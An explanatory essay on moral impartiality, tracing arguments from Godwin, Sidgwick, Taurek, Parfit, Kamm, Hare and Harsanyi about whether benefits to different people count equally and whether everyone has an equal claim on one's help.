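# Impartiality and equal moral weight: whether all people, present and future, have an equal claim on one's help

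## What it means to count everyone equally

Moral impartiality is the idea that one person's good counts as much as another's, whoever they are and whatever their relationship to the person choosing between them. Many people find this plausible in the abstract, but nearly all of them spend far more time and money on their own children than on anyone else's. Philosophers disagree about whether this partiality is a failing or part of being a good person. Economists face a version of the same problem when they add up gains to different people, or to people living at different times. In these debates, a "benefit" is an improvement in someone's wellbeing, so a hundred dollars may be a large benefit to a poor person and hardly any benefit to a rich one.

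### Godwin's fire

The standard test case comes from the English philosopher William Godwin's *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). A building is on fire, and a rescuer can save either a chambermaid or François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who is just then conceiving his book *Telemachus*. Godwin would save Fénelon, because the book would cure thousands of readers of error, vice and unhappiness, and each of them would go on to improve the lives of others. He held that this would be right even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's wife, mother or benefactor, asking, "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'?" On this view, the chambermaid herself ought to prefer the archbishop's life to her own.

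Readers found this monstrous. The essayist Thomas De Quincey called Godwin a "ghoul, or bloodless vampire" (quoted in Schultz, *The Adventures of William Godwin*, 2017). Later editions replaced the chambermaid with a valet and the mother with a father, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), Godwin never gave the case up. He did change his view of ordinary life. By 1800 he listed the "unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among the book's errors, and had come to think that love for the people near us teaches us how to benefit others and gives us a motive that can spread beyond the home.

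Godwin's verdict runs together three claims:

- People matter equally. Nobody's life or wellbeing counts for less because of who they are.
- Benefits to them are equally valuable. A benefit of a given size makes things better by the same amount whoever receives it. This is the equal-weight axiom.
- They have an equal claim on your help. If you could do as much for a stranger as for your mother, you have no more reason to help your mother.

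Someone can believe that people matter equally without accepting the equal-weight axiom. The philosopher John Taurek made such an argument in 1977, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) illustrates it with a lifeguard who can save either one drowning person or five others. Most people think the lifeguard should save the five. Taurek denied that the goods of separate people add up to an overall good, so he did not think saving the five would produce a greater total. He argued that automatically saving the five would leave the one with no chance, and that the way to show everyone equal respect is to toss a coin. Many philosophers have attacked this conclusion, but Taurek did not reach it by caring less about anyone. He and his critics disagree about whether equal respect for people requires a common scale on which the benefits to them can be summed.

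One can also accept the axiom and reject the equal claim. Thomas Nagel grants that everyone's good is equally important from what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the Universe", but asks why that point of view should dominate a person's practical reasoning, since each of us has our own life to live. A rescuer could agree with Godwin about the value of the two lives and still save the chambermaid because she is the rescuer's mother.

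Godwin's version of the fire doesn't separate these last two claims well, because saving Fénelon does more good but also means letting the rescuer's mother die. The difference is clearer if the choice is between the rescuer's mother and another chambermaid, who has as much life ahead of her and as much to enjoy in it. The equal-weight axiom then implies that the two rescues are equally good, but only the further claim, that the two women have an equal claim on the rescuer's help, implies that the rescuer might as well toss a coin.

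Godwin did not consistently hold even that people matter equally. The later text of the chapter, *Of Justice* in the Anarchy Archives, gives two grounds for preferring Fénelon: his book will do good, and he is a being "of more worth" than the valet, much as a human being is of more worth than an animal, because higher faculties allow a more refined happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality rests the case on Fénelon's contribution to society alone, which is the stronger argument. The appeal to worth can be read in two ways. Godwin may have meant that refined happiness is simply more happiness, so that Fénelon has more to lose, which is consistent with people mattering equally. But if he meant that the same amount of happiness counts for more in an archbishop, he contradicted that principle.

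Godwin used "claim" in a very strong sense. He held that a neighbour who needs ten pounds you can spare has as complete a right to it as if you had signed a bond, unless the money would do more good elsewhere. On this view, helping someone is never a favour. A weaker sense is enough to state the problem. A person has a claim on your help if their need gives you a reason to help that you have to weigh, whether or not they could justly complain when someone else's need outweighs theirs.

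### Impartial toward whom, and in what respect

Whether someone is impartial has no definite answer until we specify toward whom and in what respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry and its critics both start from Bernard Gert's analysis, on which an agent is impartial toward a group in a certain respect if and only if the agent's actions in that respect don't depend on which members of the group gain or lose by them. The entry gives the example of a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She is impartial among her children in the care she gives them, though she puts all five ahead of other people's children. She is also impartial among the job candidates, but she judges them on merit, which has no place in how she cares for her children.

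Impartiality in this formal sense is not always good. A parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two sons gets an heirloom is impartial between them, but is wrong to do so after promising it to one of them.

Brad Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* (2010), argues that Gert's analysis is also incomplete. An employer who pays larger bonuses to more productive workers is influenced by who benefits, but is still impartial as long as the bonuses depend on productivity and not on personal liking. Hooker amends the analysis so that applying a rule impartially means being guided only by the distinctions that the rule itself makes relevant. It follows that one can impartially apply a rule that favours friends and family, so impartiality in applying rules does not determine what a stranger can expect from you.

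Hooker defines impartial benevolence as treating a benefit or harm to any individual as having the same moral importance as an equal benefit or harm to anyone else. If this were your only guide in daily life, you would keep giving away money, time and effort for as long as others gained even slightly more than you lost. You would give up both kidneys and your heart if that would save three people, and you would pass your employer's money to Oxfam if you could get away with it. Hooker finds this absurd as a way for a private person to live, but thinks impartial benevolence is mandatory for someone who runs the UN's world food programme, within the limits set by prohibitions on things like fraud and murder.

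The encyclopedia credits Ronald Dworkin with another distinction, between equal treatment and treatment as an equal. A court that gave every defendant a year in jail, guilty or innocent, would treat them equally but not as equals, because it would ignore what each of them could rightly demand. In the fire, the only way to give Fénelon and the chambermaid equal treatment is to let both burn. So counting everyone equally cannot mean giving everyone the same thing. It is harder to say what treatment as an equal requires. Godwin would say that the chambermaid received it, because her interests went into the sum at full weight. A Kantian would probably doubt that counting her interests and then leaving her behind for the sake of an archbishop's readers respects her standing.

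### Whose reasons, and at which level

Godwin argued that we should ignore the pronoun "my" because two people cannot both be right to prefer their own benefactors, since my benefactor cannot be both better and worse than yours. This argument is valid only if every reason for preferring someone is a reason to rank that person higher. One might deny that by using a distinction later philosophers drew between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. An agent-neutral reason is one that everyone has alike, such as a reason to relieve suffering wherever it occurs. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it, such as my reason to help my mother and your reason to help yours. If there are agent-relative reasons, you and I can both be right to prefer our own mothers, without being committed to thinking that our own mother is the better woman or that her survival is the better outcome.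 The word "my" in such a reason is not arbitrary, because the same principle applies to everybody.

The distinction alone doesn't settle whether there are agent-relative reasons, but it does show that Godwin's question about magic is a weaker objection than it sounds. The distinction also applies well beyond family ties. Suppose that I could prevent five murders by committing one. A theory that recognises only agent-neutral reasons, and judges acts by their results, has to weigh my murder as one bad event against five. Most people think that I have a special reason not to be the murderer, and that reason is agent-relative.

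People can also be impartial at different levels. First-order impartiality is impartiality in each choice, such as how to spend an hour or some money, or whom to rescue. Second-order impartiality is impartiality in choosing the rules or dispositions that guide those choices. A rule that parents look after their own children requires them to act partially, but someone who cared equally about all children might well choose it, reasoning that children do best when particular adults are responsible for them. Hooker gives an example of the reverse, in which Stephan applies a code of rules to everyone with perfect fairness but chose the code partially, campaigning for it because it would favour his own group.

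### The main positions

These distinctions separate the main positions. The table gives each position's reason, if any, for favouring one's own people, and what it implies for a rescuer choosing between their own mother and a stranger.

| Position | Ground for favouring one's own | If the stranger would gain as much | If the stranger would gain far more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict impartialism | None in the relation itself | Save either | Save the stranger |
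| Impartialism that permits partial conduct | Rules or dispositions that an impartial judge would choose | Save the mother | Depends on the rules; from some point, the stranger |
| Moderate partialism | The relation is itself a reason, of limited weight | Save the mother | From some point, the stranger |
| Strict partialism | The relation always decides | Save the mother | Save the mother |

Godwin's first edition is the classic statement of strict impartialism. Hooker belongs in the second row, along with those contractualists who hold that the right rules are the ones everyone could accept. The two middle positions often lead to the same advice but differ about its basis. A partialist thinks that some admirable partiality cannot be traced to any impartial principle, while an impartialist thinks either that all admirable partiality can be or that no partiality is admirable. Hooker gives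 a case that makes strict partialism hard to believe. Suppose you can give either your mother one more minute of happy life or a stranger ten more years. It would be wrong to choose the minute. Hooker does not claim to know where the line falls between a minute and a decade, and describes a large grey area with vague borders.

Philosophers in the same school of ethics can hold different positions on this question. Cottingham's *Impartiality* (1998) describes some utilitarians as strict impartialists and others as defending some partiality as a means to greater welfare. Kantians derive impartiality from fairness and equal respect for persons, and tend to leave open how much partiality this allows. The Aristotelian tradition defends partiality directly, as part of virtues such as friendship that people need to develop as human beings.

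### From equal value to equal claims

The view that all people, present and future, have an equal claim on one's help is a chain of five claims:

1. A benefit of a given size is equally valuable whoever receives it.
2. This value gives everyone a reason to help.
3. No relation between the helper and the person helped outweighs those reasons.
4. The date at which a person lives makes no difference.
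5. People who may never exist count too.

Godwin moved from the first of these to the third in a few pages, and held that justice required doing all the good in one's power. If, as Peter Singer argued in 1972, people in rich countries can save strangers' lives at any time by giving money away, this duty extends well beyond emergencies like the fire. In its weaker form, the claim about relations is that a relation never outweighs a greater benefit to a stranger. A fully equal claim requires the stronger form, in which a relation does not even break a tie, whereas most people choosing between two chambermaids would save the one they were related to.

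Godwin's case also bears on the claims about time. Most of the readers whose improvement was supposed to justify saving Fénelon lived after his death, and many had not yet been born at the time of the imagined fire. Godwin gave them full weight without comment.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone who puts family first may still think that a stranger born in three hundred years has as strong a claim on their help as a stranger alive today. Someone who thinks it makes no difference when people live may still see no reason to bring a happy person into existence, since nobody goes without if that person never exists. "Whoever" in the first claim refers only to human beings, so one could accept all five claims without deciding whether a benefit to an animal is worth as much as a benefit of the same size to a person.

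## The axiom that a benefit counts the same whoever receives it

Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) gives the classic statement of the first claim in this chain, that a benefit of a given size is equally valuable whoever receives it. Sidgwick looked for moral principles that anyone who understood them would see to be true. He thought that familiar rules like keeping promises failed this test, since even someone who accepts them can sensibly ask for a justification. The few principles that passed are more abstract, and he lays them out in Book III, chapter XIII, section 3.

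### Sidgwick's principles

Sidgwick begins with justice. If it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different people. Some difference in their natures or circumstances has to justify the difference in treatment. He offers this as a correction to the Golden Rule, which he considers badly worded because a person might want help in doing wrong and be willing to give the same help in return. The corrected principle puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats others in a way they would complain of if they were treated that way themselves, but it is weak because it leaves open which differences justify different treatment.

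The principle of prudence concerns a single life. It is unreasonable to care less about a moment merely because it comes later. In Sidgwick's words: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." We may still prefer a present good because it is more certain, and a week ten years from now may matter more than this week if we will have greater means or capacities for happiness by then.

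Sidgwick then extends the reasoning to many lives. We form the idea of one person's good on the whole by comparing and adding up the goods of different moments, and the idea of universal good by doing the same with the goods of different individuals. Just as no moment counts for more because of its date, nobody's good counts for more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. He adds that a rational being has a duty to try to promote good in general, as far as possible, and not just some part of it.

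Sidgwick derives a principle of benevolence from the equal importance of each person's good and the duty to aim at good generally. Under this principle, each of us is morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, or where we are less sure what it is or whether we can bring it about. The derivation needs both premises because, as Skelton (2008) points out in *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions*, an egoist could grant that their own good is no more important than anyone else's and still hold that each person should promote only their own. Skelton also finds the principle's wording misleading, since it is unclear what it would require of someone who had no regard for their own good. Skelton reconstructs the principle as a requirement to produce as much good as we can, no matter whose it is.

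In justice, we consider people as members of a class, like triangles in geometry. Similar triangles have similar properties, but nobody adds the triangles up. In prudence, we consider moments as parts of a quantity, like the segments of a line, and in benevolence we consider persons the same way. According to the equal-weight axiom, what a benefit adds to universal good depends only on its size, just as what a segment adds to a line depends only on its length.

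The comparison has a weak point. The moments of a life all belong to one person, who can endure an hour in the dentist's chair and then enjoy years without toothache, but nobody lives through the good of everyone. Shaver's *Sidgwick’s Axioms and Consequentialism* quotes a passage in which Sidgwick recognizes this and allows an egoist to resist the argument on the ground that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental".

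Sidgwick makes one exception to the equal importance of each person's good, for cases where there are "special grounds" for believing that favouring one person will produce more good. Suppose two patients need the same dose of a drug, and one would recover fully while the other would barely improve. The patient who would recover should have it because the benefit is larger, not because that patient matters more. Common-sense morality recognises other grounds for favouring someone, such as a promise, a debt of gratitude or what the person deserves. Shaver reads each of Sidgwick's axioms as stating one duty without claiming that it is the only one, so that people who accept these other grounds need not reject the principle outright.

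Shaver argues that if Sidgwick's principle were only about value, it would not need the "unless" exception, because a unit of good is worth the same in your life as in mine whether or not somebody could produce two units elsewhere. Shaver concludes that the principle tells us how to choose, namely to be indifferent between equal amounts of good and to prefer a larger amount to a smaller one. This reading is plausible, but the claim about value can also stand by itself, and economists and philosophers have since made that claim precise.

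### Anonymity and equal weight

Take a fixed group of *n* people and describe each outcome by a list of numbers (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ), where wᵢ measures how well person *i*'s life goes as a whole. Assume that the numbers are comparable between people, so that one unit is the same size of benefit for everybody. Two conditions on the ranking of outcomes are then easy to confuse:

- Anonymity: rearranging the numbers in a list among the *n* people gives an outcome exactly as good. In symbols, (w₁, …, wₙ) is as good as (w_π(1), …, w_π(n)) for every permutation π.
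- The equal-weight axiom: for any list, any benefit *b* and any two people *i* and *j*, adding *b* to wᵢ gives an outcome exactly as good as adding *b* to wⱼ.

The equal-weight axiom implies anonymity. Suppose we take *b* units of wellbeing from Ann and give them to Ben. The outcomes before and after differ only in which of the two has those *b* units, so by the axiom they are equally good. A series of such transfers can turn any list of wellbeing levels into any other with the same total, so all lists with the same total are equally good. Swapping who has which life leaves the total unchanged, so the outcome is exactly as good. If we add the Pareto principle, on which an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, then a larger total is always better.

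The converse does not hold. Suppose the first number in each pair is Ann's wellbeing and the second is Ben's. Anonymity implies that (10, 2) and (2, 10) are equally good, but it does not determine whether (6, 6) or (11, 3) is better, since neither is a rearrangement of the other. At least three rules for ranking those two outcomes are consistent with anonymity.

| Rule | (10, 2) or (2, 10) | (6, 6) | (11, 3) | Better of (6, 6) and (11, 3) |
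|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of wellbeing | 12 | 12 | 14 | (11, 3) |
| Level of the worst off | 2 | 6 | 3 | (6, 6) |
| Sum of square roots | 4.58 | 4.90 | 5.05 | (11, 3) |

Of these rules, only the sum satisfies the equal-weight axiom. Moving four units from Ann to Ben turns (10, 2) into (6, 6), which leaves the sum unchanged but is an improvement under both of the other rules.

Anonymity still has substantive implications, especially when combined with the Pareto principle. Together they imply that (11, 3) is better than (2, 10), even though Ben drops from 10 to 3. By anonymity, (2, 10) is exactly as good as (10, 2), and by Pareto, (11, 3) is better than (10, 2) because it is better for both people.

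### Priority to the worse off

The square-root rule is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. Raising Ben from 2 to 3 adds 0.32 to the sum of square roots, while raising Ann from 10 to 11 adds 0.15. Raising Ann from 10 to 12 adds 0.30, so under this rule one unit for Ben is better than two for Ann.

In a lecture on equality and priority, the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses a case from Thomas Nagel. Nagel imagines having two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Nagel assumes that the suburb would benefit the healthy child substantially more than the city would benefit the disabled child. He thinks it is still more urgent to help the disabled child, although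 a large enough difference in the benefits could outweigh this urgency.

A parent who agrees with Nagel need not love one child more than the other. If the other child had been born with the disability, that child's needs would have been the more urgent. This is why prioritarians can accept anonymity. They give extra weight to whoever is worse off, and a sum of square roots is the same in any order, so the outcome is equally good if two people swap positions. But they reject the equal-weight axiom, because they think a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone at a lower level. They must also reject Sidgwick's claim that one should never prefer one's own smaller good to another person's greater good. A prioritarian at level 2 can think it better to gain one unit herself than for someone at level 10 to gain two. Sidgwick's special grounds include only the amount of good at stake, not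 how badly off someone is.

Prioritarians give extra weight to gains in wellbeing for people who are worse off. This is different from the point that money does more for the poor, which someone who ranks outcomes by total wellbeing can also accept. Prioritarians do not object to inequality as such. Reducing Ann from 10 to 2 without helping Ben would remove all the inequality in (10, 2), but the square-root rule counts the change only as a loss.

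Prioritarianism sometimes favours an outcome with less total wellbeing. It also does not determine how much priority to give the worse off. Summing square roots and summing logarithms are both prioritarian, but square roots rank (11, 3) above (6, 6), while logarithms rank (6, 6) higher, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the levels, and 36 is more than 33. Someone who gave ever greater priority to the worse off would come close to considering only the worst off. The equal-weight axiom avoids the choice of how much priority to give, but that convenience is little reason to believe it.

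### Taurek's coin

Prioritarians and utilitarians disagree about how much a benefit counts, but agree that we should add up the benefits to different people. Taurek (1977) rejects this addition in *Should the Numbers Count?* He imagines owning a supply of a drug that six strangers need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think it obvious that the five should get the drug because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks for whom they are worse. They are worse for each of the five, but David's death is worse for David, and Taurek does not accept that one outcome is simply worse, rather than worse for someone.

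If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five from one room rather than one from another, because the five together are worth more to him. He does not think about people this way. He would save a stranger's arm because the stranger would miss it, so he looks at what each person stands to lose. If five people die, none of them loses more because the other four died too, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Taurek takes the same view of pain, arguing that a crowd of people with minor headaches cannot reasonably ask you to suffer a migraine for their sake if no single one of them could.

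Since Taurek is equally concerned for all six strangers, he would toss a coin, and he would do the same if it were fifty people against one. He does not clearly say that the toss is a duty, and Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, doubts that he thought so. Taurek holds that he could give David the drug without a toss if David were a friend. Others who agree that one may save the smaller group disagree about the coin. Elizabeth Anscombe saw no need for one, and Jens Timmermann requires a weighted lottery.

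Taurek does allow numbers to matter indirectly. Suppose islanders jointly buy an evacuation ship without knowing where any of them will be when a volcano erupts. Each maximises their own chance of rescue by agreeing that the ship will go to the larger group, so the captain ought to go there. But if most islanders always live in the north, those in the south have no such reason to agree, and Taurek denies that the policy would then show equal concern for them.

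### Parfit's and Kamm's replies

Parfit answered Taurek a year later in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). One of Taurek's arguments is that if David owned the drug, he could permissibly keep it to save himself, so someone else may give David's survival priority too. Parfit replies that David's permission is agent-relative, meaning that it allows him to save himself but does not extend to a bystander who has nothing to lose. Without that distinction, anyone who may spare themselves a minor pain rather than relieve a stranger's agony could also spare one stranger a minor pain and leave another in agony, which few people would accept.

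Parfit's reply about adding applies to Sidgwick's comparison. A person might reasonably think that fifty minor headaches are worse than one migraine, because they would suffer more in total. Parfit argues that if we understand "a sum of suffering" within one life, we understand it across fifty lives, because the phrase means the same thing in both cases. Anyone who insists that a sum must be felt by one person could equally insist that it be felt at one moment, and then a pain of any intensity would hardly matter if it was brief enough.

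This refutes the idea that adding suffering across people makes no sense. But it does not prove that suffering spread across people matters as much morally as the same amount borne by one person. The person with fifty headaches bears all of them, while each of fifty people bears only one. Taurek can use this difference to argue that there is more suffering when more people suffer, but that the outcome is no worse. Parfit knew of nobody else who believed this except perhaps C. S. Lewis, who wrote that a million fellow sufferers add no more pain.

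Still, many people share Taurek's intuition about the headaches, and Parfit offers another explanation of it. Perhaps we want to save one person from a great harm, rather than many from small ones, because that person would otherwise be the worst off. To test this, Parfit asks whether we ought to save one person with arthritis from going blind rather than save any number of blind people from arthritis. The single person faces the greater harm but would not end up worse off than the others. If we no longer think the single person must come first, our intuition was about giving priority to the worst off, and it doesn't support the view that harms to different people don't add up.

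Frances Kamm's Aggregation Argument tries to show that five deaths are worse than one without adding anything up. Daniel Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, sets it out with three people, Al, Bob and Cait, each of whom will have a wellbeing of 100 if saved and 0 if not:

1. Saving only Al, (100, 0, 0), is exactly as good as saving only Bob, (0, 100, 0), by anonymity.
2. Saving Bob and Cait, (0, 100, 100), is better than saving only Bob, by the Pareto principle.
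3. So saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Al.

The same steps work for five people against one. They use only anonymity, the Pareto principle and the assumption that equally good outcomes are interchangeable in comparisons, so prioritarians can accept the conclusion as readily as utilitarians. Under a rule that compares only the worst off, the two outcomes would tie, because somebody is at 0 either way. To satisfy the Pareto principle, the rule would have to compare the next worst off as well.

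Muñoz thinks that Taurek should reject anonymity for outcomes. Taurek could say that Al's survival and Bob's are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are good in different ways, so one cannot stand in for the other. Saving Bob and Cait would then be better than saving Bob alone, but not better than saving Al. This view is coherent, but it probably doesn't justify tossing a coin to decide between saving fifty people and saving one. Two things on a par can both be worse than a third. For instance, saving one person's finger may be on a par with saving another's, but neither is as good as saving a life. Someone could therefore accept parity between individual lives and still think that saving fifty people is clearly better than saving one.

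Kamm's Balancing Argument concerns equal treatment more directly. If we can help either Al or Bob but not both, their claims balance. Suppose that Cait then joins Bob's side and we go on deciding exactly as before. Her presence makes no difference, so it seems that we have not counted her. In *Aggregation and Two Moral Methods* (2005), Kamm returns to this argument, which the philosopher Thomas Scanlon had also used, and to Michael Otsuka's criticism of it. Parfit drew a similar connection between equality and numbers: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

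Muñoz denies that treating people as equals implies a duty to save the larger group, and compares the dispute to a choice between voting rules. One extra vote breaks a tie under majority rule but not under a rule that requires unanimity. The unanimity rule still treats voters as equals, since each has the same veto and exchanging two voters' preferences never changes the result. Taurek's view resembles this rule because one person's claim is enough to prevent any number of opposing claims from creating a duty to save the larger group. Muñoz still finds Taurek's view nearly incredible, but conjectures that no argument from neutral premises can settle whether numbers count.

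One can also agree with Taurek that there is a reason to toss a coin, and still save the five. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between them and David, but that the greater good of saving five people overrides fairness. Parfit likewise grants that there is some case for giving David a chance, but thinks the other five lives outweigh it. David is unlucky to be alone on his side, and a coin toss could only transfer that bad luck to someone else.

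## Arguments for the axiom

Sidgwick held that the equal importance of everyone's good is self-evident. Later writers tried to support the same conclusion with premises that a doubter might find easier to accept. These premises concern the meaning of "ought", rational choice under risk, or the evolutionary origins of our moral beliefs.

### Self-evidence

Sidgwick knew that people often mistake habit or strong feeling for insight, so he set four tests for a claim that appears self-evident. Its terms must be clear and precise, it must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, and it must be consistent with other claims that seem self-evident. Other people must also agree with it, because when two people of equally good judgement disagree about a claim, one of them is mistaken, and neither has reason to assume it is the other.

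Ordinary moral rules fail these tests, in Sidgwick's view. Nearly everyone agrees that you ought to keep your promises, but the rule is vague. It is unclear, for example, whether a promise still binds you if circumstances have changed radically and the person you made it to has died. If we add exceptions to settle such cases, the rule becomes precise, but it no longer seems obvious and people no longer agree on it.

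In *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, Hurka argues that Sidgwick's own principles have the same defect. Sidgwick lacked the concept of an other-things-equal duty, which W. D. Ross introduced in 1930. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend and come across the victims of an accident on the way. Other things equal, you ought to keep the promise, and other things equal, you ought to help the victims. These duties don't contradict each other, even though you can't fulfil both. The duty to help is stronger here, but you may still owe your friend something for not turning up.

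Sidgwick's principle of benevolence could state a duty that holds other things equal or a duty all things considered. On the first reading, we should promote other people's good as much as our own, but a promise or a prohibition on killing can outweigh this duty. That is plausible, and Kant could accept it, as Sidgwick says he did. On the second reading, the principle permits killing an innocent person whenever this would produce slightly more good for others, which Kant plainly did not believe. The principle seems self-evident on the first reading but supports utilitarianism only on the second.

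Sidgwick also had little evidence that others accepted the axiom. He cites only two philosophers, Kant and Samuel Clarke. He adds that a "plain man" would say without hesitation that it was wrong to seek his own happiness if it meant sacrificing someone else's greater happiness. Parfit called this claim "simply false".

One might reply that Sidgwick needs only the weaker duty, because if no other principle passes the tests, nothing can outweigh benevolence. Hurka answers that utilitarianism would then depend on eleven chapters of argument against other principles, and would no longer be self-evident. Those chapters also tend to treat the rival rules as absolute, so their arguments are weaker against a view like Ross's.

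This criticism mostly concerns duty. Someone who thinks promises and prohibitions are binding can agree that a stranger's good is as important as their own from the point of view of the universe. But that claim is closer to anonymity than to the equal-weight axiom. Prioritarians have thought carefully about the axiom and reject it, so it is not self-evident by Sidgwick's fourth test. Anonymity does better on that test, though a defender of Taurek might reject it too.

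### Universalizability

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare tried to reach equal weight from the logic of moral language, first in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and then in *Moral Thinking* (1981). His argument has four steps:

1. If I judge that I ought to do something to you, I must make the same judgement about every case with the same general features, including an imaginary one in which I have your position and your preferences.
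2. To make such a judgement sincerely is to prescribe the act, and so to want it done in all those cases.
3. If I fully understand what it is like to be you, I now want, for the case in which I am in your place, what you want, and just as strongly.
4. I then have to weigh your preferences and mine as if they were all my own, so the stronger ones win.

Hare imagines a creditor who wonders whether he ought to have his debtor jailed, as the law allows. Suppose the creditor's wish to jail him has a strength of 4, and the debtor's wish to stay free has a strength of 10. If the creditor fully imagines the debtor's position, he acquires a wish of strength 10 not to go to jail in that position, and he can no longer prescribe jail. When more people are involved, he must imagine being each of them in turn. In this method, each preference counts only according to its strength. Hare invented an "archangel"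 who could apply it without error, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the archangel among the ideal observers that philosophers have used to define moral judgement. Hare's argument yields the equal-weight axiom only if satisfying people's preferences is what makes their lives go well.

The usual objection is that a consistent racist can pass the formal test in the first step. A rule that people with dark skin should be slaves doesn't name any individual, so it is universal in form. A racist who sincerely accepts that he too should be a slave if he turned out to have dark skin does not contradict himself. More respectable views also pass, such as the rule that all parents should put their own children first. As Hurka says of Sidgwick's similar principle of justice, most opponents of consequentialism accept universalizability, so it cannot count against them.

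Hare called the consistent racist a fanatic. He replied that a racist who took the third step would acquire the preferences of everyone he wanted to enslave, and his attachment to the racial ideal would have to be stronger than all of those preferences together. This reply depends on the claim that understanding someone's preferences means coming to share them. A racist might know exactly how much slaves suffer and still want to be kept as a slave if he were one of them. Hare would have to say that this man doesn't really understand, which seems to build equal concern into the definition of understanding. The racist might also object to having his ideal weighed as one more preference, since he thinks it is correct and not merely something he wants.

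### An equal chance of being anyone

A decade before Hare's *Freedom and Reason*, the economist John Harsanyi described impartiality in terms of a choice under risk rather than imagining every position in turn. In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), he proposed that people judge a society impartially when they judge it as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it.

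The argument uses expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. If someone's preferences satisfy its axioms, we can assign a utility to each outcome so that the value of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with fruit. If you like bananas best and coconuts least, and are indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, then the strawberry's utility is halfway between those of the other two.

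One version of the argument has three premises. First, one prospect is at least as good as another if and only if a rational and sympathetic observer, with an equal chance of taking each person's place, would like it at least as much. Second, when the observer imagines taking Ann's place, she takes on Ann's tastes and ranks prospects by how good they are for Ann. Third, the observer's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. In a society of *n* people, the value of an outcome is then (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, the average of their utilities. If the population is fixed, the average ranks outcomes in the same order as the total.

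In the case of Ann and Bob, suppose for now that utility equals wellbeing. The observer sees (6, 6) as a certain 6 and (11, 3) as an even chance of 11 or 3. That even chance has an expected utility of 7, so she prefers (11, 3).

People have equal weight in this argument because the observer has an equal chance of being each of them. Someone who thought Ann more important than Bob could give the observer a two-thirds chance of being Ann, and the rest of the argument would still be valid. So the argument shows what equal weight implies but gives no reason to accept it. It also treats a distribution as a gamble. An observer who picks (11, 3) takes a risk and may benefit from it, but Bob is certain to get 3 so that Ann can have 11.

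John Rawls used a similar device to reach a different conclusion. In his "original position", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, free and equal people agree on principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their personal characteristics and their social and historical circumstances. Rawls gives them no probabilities of being one person or another. He argues that they would choose the option whose worst position is best, a rule known as maximin, and so would prefer (6, 6) to (11, 3). These numbers simplify his view, because he compared shares of basic goods such as liberties, opportunities and income rather than levels of wellbeing.

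Harsanyi (1975) replied that maximin would lead to absurd decisions and force us to discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone fortunate in wealth, health or talent. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes the equal-chance approach as treating equals equally *before* they know their positions. Rawls wanted principles that the worst off could still accept afterwards. Both approaches are impartial, because neither lets people favour themselves. They lead to different rankings because Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about how people should choose when they don't know who they will be. Ignorance of one's identity therefore cannot by itself establish the equal-weight axiom.

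### The aggregation theorem

Two years after proposing the observer, Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, published a theorem that does not need one. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises as follows:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
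- The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
- The Pareto principle holds for prospects, in a form that also makes two prospects equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone.

These premises imply that overall value is a weighted sum of people's utilities. Let Ann's and Bob's utilities each run from 0 for that person's worst possible life to 1 for their best. Let V(a, b) be the overall value of an outcome in which Ann has utility *a* and Bob has utility *b*, with V(0, 0) = 0.

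1. Compare two coin tosses. The first gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Either way, Ann has an even chance of *a* or 0 and Bob has an even chance of *b* or 0. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall.
2. By expected utility theory, ½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b). Since V(0, 0) = 0, it follows that V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).
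3. For Ann, a life with utility *a* is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *a* of her best life and otherwise her worst. If Bob is at 0 throughout, the two are also equally good overall, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). By the same reasoning, V(0, b) = b × V(0, 1).

If we call V(1, 0) Ann's weight and V(0, 1) Bob's weight, then V(a, b) is Ann's weight times *a* plus Bob's weight times *b*. The same reasoning works for any number of people. It assumes that any life for Ann can be combined with any life for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say Harsanyi's own proof relied on this assumption without stating it. Later proofs avoid it, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a new self-contained proof.

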